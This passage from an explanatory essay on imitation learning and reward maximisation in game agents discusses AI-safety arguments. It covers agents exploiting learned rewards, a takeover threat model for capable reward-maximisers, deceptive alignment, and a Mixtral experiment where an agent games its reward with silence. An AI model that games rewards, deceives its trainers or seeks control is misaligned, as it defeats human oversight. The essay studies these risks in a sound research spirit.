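Arimura and colleagues claim human-likeness only for individual actions. Their measure counts an action as a miss even if a person might reasonably have done the same, and no one judged how the agents looked as they played. The experiment is still useful because it separates three things a designer may want. The reward made the agents finish levels and gave them a style, and imitation changed how they used the controls.

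### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can also help to create the reward by comparing clips of the agent's play. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give a higher total to the clip they prefer. Researchers usually assume that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two clips. If one clip's total is 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. This is the idea behind Elo ratings, with clips in place of players. It suits goals that people recognise but can't describe, though the judges have to see the behaviour before they can compare it.

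Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used demonstrations so that the agent would produce something worth comparing. They cloned an expert's play in nine Atari games, then improved the clone with a reward learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The agents never saw the game's score. They beat pure imitation in seven games and outscored people in two, Pong and Enduro. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a beginner rarely reaches anything a judge could prefer.

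In most of these experiments, a program chose the better clip using the game's score. When people chose instead, the results were usually similar, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To encourage exploration, the judges tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the promising behaviour and got no further. The designers who rewarded a cyclist for riding towards the goal had made the same mistake.

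Agents can also exploit errors in a learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose while the real score collapsed. The problem didn't persist when people kept making comparisons during training, because they saw the new behaviour and marked it down. Comparisons are therefore a poor substitute for supervision if the developer collects them only once and doesn't monitor the agent afterwards.

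Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied a similar sequence to the Xbox combat game Bleeding Edge. They wanted an agent to cross its starting island and use a particular one of three launch pads. An agent that acts at random almost never reaches any pad. A network trained on 9,875 hours of human play reached one 56% of the time, and further training on 300 successful runs raised this to 89%, spread over all three pads. Jelley and colleagues then used comparisons to steer the agent towards the pad they wanted. Because they built the reward model on the imitator's own network, it needed only about 100 comparisons to rank more than 90% of new pairs correctly.

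The agent soon used the left pad consistently, but after a day of training it succeeded with the right pad only about 40% of the time. Almost none of its successful runs to that pad had begun at the starting points on the right, so there was little success from those points to reinforce. Training first on the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest solved the problem. The 300 selected runs had made the agent more reliable but less varied, and reinforcement learning needs some variety.

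A program made these comparisons too, based on which pad the agent reached and how quickly. The experiment shows that the training method works on a modern console game with little feedback, but not how well it captures a subtle style, since a programmer could have written this preference in one line of code.

### What the designer still has to supply

All of these methods save the designer some work, but none removes it completely.

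| Method | From people | From the designer |
|---|---|---|
| piKL and Diplodocus | recorded games | a reward for winning, and λ |
| Anchored self-play in traffic | about 30 minutes of driving | a simple reward, a simulator and the strength of the anchor |
| Penalty on unfamiliar situations | a trusted policy, such as a good clone | a reward that works in ordinary play, and the strength of the penalty |
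| Adversarial imitation | recordings of the behaviour wanted | a game to practise in |
| Reward, then imitation, in Mario | recordings sorted by style | rewards for progress and style, and the weight of the imitation reward |
| Learned reward | comparisons throughout training, and usually demonstrations | instructions for the judges |
| Matilda | recorded games by players of the right strength | a strong engine |

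The weight between reward and human-likeness is the hardest of these to choose. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a formula for it, but using it requires the correlation between the written reward and the true one, and a designer who knew the true reward could optimise it directly. Arimura and colleagues searched for the weight that gave the best agreement with human actions, and found a different one for each of their three agents. That works if the goal is to match human actions, but a studio that cares whether players enjoy an opponent would have to train several versions and let people play against them.

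## Would imitation keep a very capable system within human bounds?

A studio can discard an agent that plays in an unacceptable way and train another, but people might not get a second chance with a far more capable system acting in the real world. A reward-maximiser much more skilled than the CoastRunners agent might take over whatever produces its reward and stop people from interfering, because that could be the surest way to keep the reward high. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider this likely for sufficiently capable agents if the actions available to the agents make it possible and several other assumptions hold. An accurate copy of a person shouldn't behave this way, because people don't.

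### The argument for copying people

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very capable system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. Better imitation makes such an error less likely, whereas getting better at optimising a flawed written reward can make things worse.

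The argument is only about extinction. An imitator could still lie or cheat, as people do. The argument also doesn't cover a system that learns first by imitation and then by reward, which is how developers train the leading language models.

The argument depends on how accurate the copy is. Suppose people never take a certain disastrous action, and a clone takes it once in 1,000 decisions. The divergence that behaviour cloning minimises, KL(person‖clone), is then only log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 per decision. But over 1,000 decisions the clone has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once, so a low training error doesn't rule out rare disasters. Taking control of humanity is different because it would need a long series of well-chosen actions. Random errors would hardly ever produce one, so the argument fails here only if the clone's errors add up to a competent plan.

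The answer also depends on whom the system copies and in what situations. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, one reader points out that an imitation of a person might think very fast without being qualitatively more intelligent. A fast imitator, or thousands of copies of one, could still do things that no single person can. Recordings of ordinary people don't show how they would behave with that much power.

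### Krueger's objection

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (David Krueger, 2019) gives a reason why a clone's errors might add up to a plan. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn something close to human planning. It probably won't learn exactly the right process. For example, it may learn to plan without a person's limit on how far ahead to look. It may then plan towards goals that people don't share, and such a planner is likely to seek things that help with many goals, such as resources.

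Suppose a program that plans without limit is 50 bits shorter than one that also describes the person's limits. A learner that halves a program's initial probability for every extra bit starts out favouring the unlimited planner by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, to one. Those odds halve each time the person takes an action to which the limited planner gave twice the probability that the unlimited planner did. After 50 such actions the two programs are equally probable, and after 100 the limited planner is favoured by about a quadrillion to one. The outcome therefore depends on whether the recordings contain enough actions on which the two planners disagree.

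Krueger himself offers three counter-arguments. The person being imitated may know things about the situation that the imitator doesn't, which could make the learned solution look very different. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless. Developers could also restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan. He says he is significantly uncertain about how much the problem matters.

Another commenter replied that a good enough classifier could detect dangerous departures from human behaviour, much as the classifier in adversarial imitation detects a kart drifting off course. Krueger answered that he did not expect developers to make imitation indistinguishable from human behaviour in the coming decades. He also warned that a system trained only to predict might still behave as if it sought influence, though he sees some truth in the common intuition that such a system is safe because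 nothing in its training rewards it for influencing the world.

### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in four steps:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will find that the simpler idea explains some of the human actions it observes.
3. In similar situations, it will therefore pursue X in the best possible way.
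4. The best possible way usually involves gaining complete control over humanity, to make sure of X.

They reject the second and third steps. Against the third, they argue that a predictor has to explain all of its data. Even if a few recorded actions happened to be optimal, the model would have to treat people as ordinary humans in most situations and as perfect planners in a few, which is more complicated than a single account of human behaviour. A dataset made up entirely of optimal actions would avoid this problem, but it's unclear how anyone could collect one, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal.

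They dispute the second step, arguing that no human action looks like the kind of planning that leads to disaster. People may agonise over the wording of a paper for hours, or work for years to make smaller computer chips, but they don't first take over the world to be sure of success. They think Krueger's argument uses "competence" in two senses, since the imitator learns sensible, goal-directed effort like that in the recordings but is then expected to act by using every available resource.

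They also consider a weaker version, in which the learner confuses two explanations because the two differ only slightly. Training scores an explanation by its fit to the data, regardless of how similar it is to a better one. If a small change would improve the fit, they expect an advanced learning algorithm to make it.

This is a good answer to the claim that an imitator would mistake people for world-conquering planners. It's less convincing about what an imitator would do in situations that no recording covers. Nobody in the recordings could have taken over the world, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about what they would do if they could. Their everyday behaviour is better evidence, because a ruthless planner would cheat whenever nobody was looking, and most people don't. An imitator that copies people's limited abilities as well as their aims couldn't devise a plan that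 no person could.

Krueger's argument therefore assumes that the learner drops the limits of human planning but keeps the planning itself. Cohen and Hutter assume that ordinary recordings teach those limits well enough for them to hold everywhere. Neither assumption has been proved. A network might also learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is, in which case the greatest danger would come partway through training.

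### Goal-directed parts inside a predictor

An imitator might also be dangerous if part of it had its own goal. To predict a strong chess player, for example, a network may need to search for good moves, and a part that searches for ways to achieve a goal could in principle have a different goal from the player's. Researchers call such a part an inner optimiser or mesa-optimiser. The other arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly involve some version of this problem.

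| Argument | The worry | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | A part that decides what the predictor should think about seizes resources to improve its predictions | Its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world |
| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The predictor suspects that alien beings are producing its data, and copies the "mistakes" they would insert to gain influence | It is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world like ours |
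| Character destiny (Branwen) | A text imitator continues a story in which an AI takes over the world | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that works |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | To simulate human reasoning about means and ends, the imitator must contain such reasoning, which then pursues its own ends | Computing a plan doesn't carry it out |
| Deceptive alignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | A part with its own goal predicts well in training to avoid being changed, then pursues its goal in use | It has no reason to expect a future beyond the next training step, and training would wear it away |

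Not all of these authors consider the danger likely. Christiano thinks his argument may be right, and Branwen thinks his scenario is only plausible enough to discuss.

Deceptive alignment is the hardest to dismiss. Cohen and Hutter reason that, during training, the part of the network with a hidden goal contributes only by approving the output of another part that does the actual imitation. A component that approves everything could do the same job, so training should replace the hidden part or use its parameters for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is harder to make if the same parameters are used for both imitation and the hidden goal, though they think a more careful version still works.

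Their other reply seems weaker for language models because it relies on the hidden part having no simple way to learn that its choices affect the world. A language model's training text describes how developers train and use language models, so learning this may take little extra complexity. However, Hubinger and colleagues' examples involved agents that learn from rewards, and Cohen and Hutter are right that examples from one kind of training don't show what another will produce.

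### Can an imitator become very capable?

The safety argument matters less if pure imitation can't produce a very capable system. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation can't copy a long process of learning. Byrnes imagines a network trained to predict the moves of an Atari agent as it improves from random play over a million steps. The agent improves by changing its weights, but the imitator's weights stay fixed after training, so the imitator would have to reproduce all that learning in its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could find the agent's learning algorithm, but Byrnes doesn't expect a real network to.

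By the same reasoning, an imitator might copy a person as they were before or after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. One commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes doubts that notes can replace changes to the weights when the ideas are new. His argument doesn't apply to systems that also learn from rewards, but those systems lose the protection that Cohen and Hutter claim for imitators.

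Approval-directed agents, an idea Christiano developed in the 2010s, fall between imitating people and maximising a reward. A Minecraft agent that tries to maximise the rating a judge will give its waterfall might score higher by hiding the ugly side. An approval-directed agent instead chooses the plan the judge would approve of now if they knew what it involved. The judge would reject a plan to mislead them, even if it would win a high rating later.

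In practice, the agent would have to use a learned model of the judge, since no person could check every plan it considers. The agent could exploit errors in that model, as agents exploit other learned rewards. The model also can't assess a plan the judge wouldn't understand. Such an agent can do things nobody has demonstrated, but it still depends on how much its judge knows.

### Holding a reward-maximiser close to an imitator

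A penalty for departing from a learned imitator, like the one in piKL, lets an agent become more skilled than the imitator. Cohen and colleagues show that such a penalty may not keep a very capable agent close to the people the imitator copied.

Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because of uncertainty about what people do. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the imitator by log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The penalty measures only this divergence, so it stays finite even though the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

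Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator, written ξ, that considers every program that could have produced the recorded actions. It gives shorter programs more weight at first and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Let U be what the agent maximises, such as its total reward, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best possible, there is a policy π that is expected to score more than v and satisfies

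KL(π‖ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) ] / log 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and d is a small constant for the code of a planner. The last K is for a number the planner needs, v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. In words, after a new event that is simple to describe, an agent can switch to nearly perfect reward-maximisation without moving far from the imitator.

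To see why, suppose we add the code "after E happens for the first time, maximise U" to any program that predicts people well. The two programs make identical predictions before E happens, so no recording is evidence against the longer one. If the added code is Δ bits long, the imitator must give the altered programs at least 2^(−Δ) of its belief. An agent that follows the added instruction then has a total divergence of at most Δ × log 2, which is within the theorem's bound.

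If Δ is 1,000 bits, the penalty for the switch is at most 693, or less than 0.001 per decision over a million decisions. The theorem holds regardless of how safely the people behaved.

More training data helps very slowly, because it only makes simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the first match of 2027 is a new event for an imitator trained on every earlier match, yet it can be described in a few words.

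The theorem doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe. An imitator that samples from its predictions might follow the added instruction with a probability of around 2^(−1000), so in practice it never would. A reward-maximiser, by contrast, searches for such possibilities and adopts them as its policy.

However, the result shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. Nobody can build the ideal imitator either, and high reward is dangerous only if the reward is badly wrong. Other penalties can still be worse. For example, a developer could limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability the two policies give to any set of outcomes. Only the actions that are best for the reward would then become more likely, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person.

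### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, wrote the student's. A program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent had a fixed budget of divergence from it for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20.

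With a budget of 10, the agent can settle on a kind of conversation that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 attempts (e¹⁰), or about once in 485 million with a budget of 20.

The agents learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty lines used much of an agent's budget, but once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. Agents with a budget of 20 also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. Those with a budget of 10 stayed silent only part of the time.

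Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 silence became more frequent. A developer who sets a small allowance for each decision should therefore add it up over a whole game, since the total may be large enough to allow a complete change of behaviour.

When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it chose Mixtral's own over the budget-10 agents' 85% of the time and over the budget-20 agents' 89% of the time. The researchers consider it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from the imitator's.

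The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent using its budget to switch to a simple behaviour that the imitator then continues. It doesn't show that maximising reward is a simple behaviour, which the theorem also requires. The experiment was small, with three agents at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. Silence is also a mild failure, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models.

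### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a "pessimistic" one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person what to do.

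Suppose three models of a goalkeeper are still plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush out | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Stay on the line | 20% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Walk off the pitch | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary average of the three models gives walking off a probability of 0.33%, so a reward-maximiser could choose it for a penalty of log 300, or 5.7. With the pessimistic imitator, the penalty is infinite. In general, if the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so penalising departures from the imitator is at least as strict as penalising departures from the person.

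A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely, including itself. Lowering the parameter α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but leads to more requests. If w is the initial weight of the true model, the chance of ever dropping it is at most α/w.

Requests become rarer over time, because the models left in the set come to agree. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

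E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking for help at a steady rate for ever. But with four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the sum's limit is about 10¹⁶. That would let the imitator ask one time in ten for about 10¹⁹ decisions, so the guarantee has little practical value in this case.

The imitator did much better in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's toy example, where it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. It asked for help with about 4% of the choices it faced, or 1.5% of all steps, since on most steps no client needed a restaurant.

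The method has two larger problems. First, the models the imitator considers must include the true model of the person, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many real settings. Second, nobody yet knows how to approximate the method with a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several networks separately might be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

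An agent needs to ask for help, or have some other protection, whenever mistakes are permanent. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, the agent can't safely learn which is which by trying them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

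Their guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the agent's total loss over T decisions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). EA's goalkeeper receives about 110 numbers. With that many, the bound on average loss per decision would fall by only about 6% over a million decisions. This is a worst-case bound, and real agents may do much better.

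Pessimism can also guide a reward-maximiser directly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes a pessimistic agent that also asks its mentor for help less and less. They expect this agent to outperform some mentors significantly, which they don't expect of an imitator, but they have only informal arguments that it would do so in complex environments.

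### How far does the evidence from games reach?

Games provide good evidence that reward-maximisers find strategies nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that imitation is safe. A clone that acts only through a game controller can't take over anything, so its not doing so doesn't show that imitation is safe. The failures of game-playing clones fit Cohen and Hutter's view fairly well. Clones fall off tracks and get stuck against obstacles, which looks like incompetence rather than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. But most clones plan very little, so they don't test Krueger's concern about a learner that plans too well.

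If a developer falls back on maximisation because a system can't copy people, as Arbital suggests for the block-stacking robot, the developer needs some other reason to think the system is safe.

Developers could use games to test Cohen and colleagues' theorem more directly, without harming anyone outside the game. The Diplomacy and traffic experiments measured whether anchored agents stayed close to human play in ordinary conditions. A developer could instead add an event that no recording contains, such as a new object on the map, and offer a large reward for behaviour that no player has shown. If the agent plays like a human until the object appears and then switches to the rewarded behaviour, the anchor has failed in the way the theorem describes.
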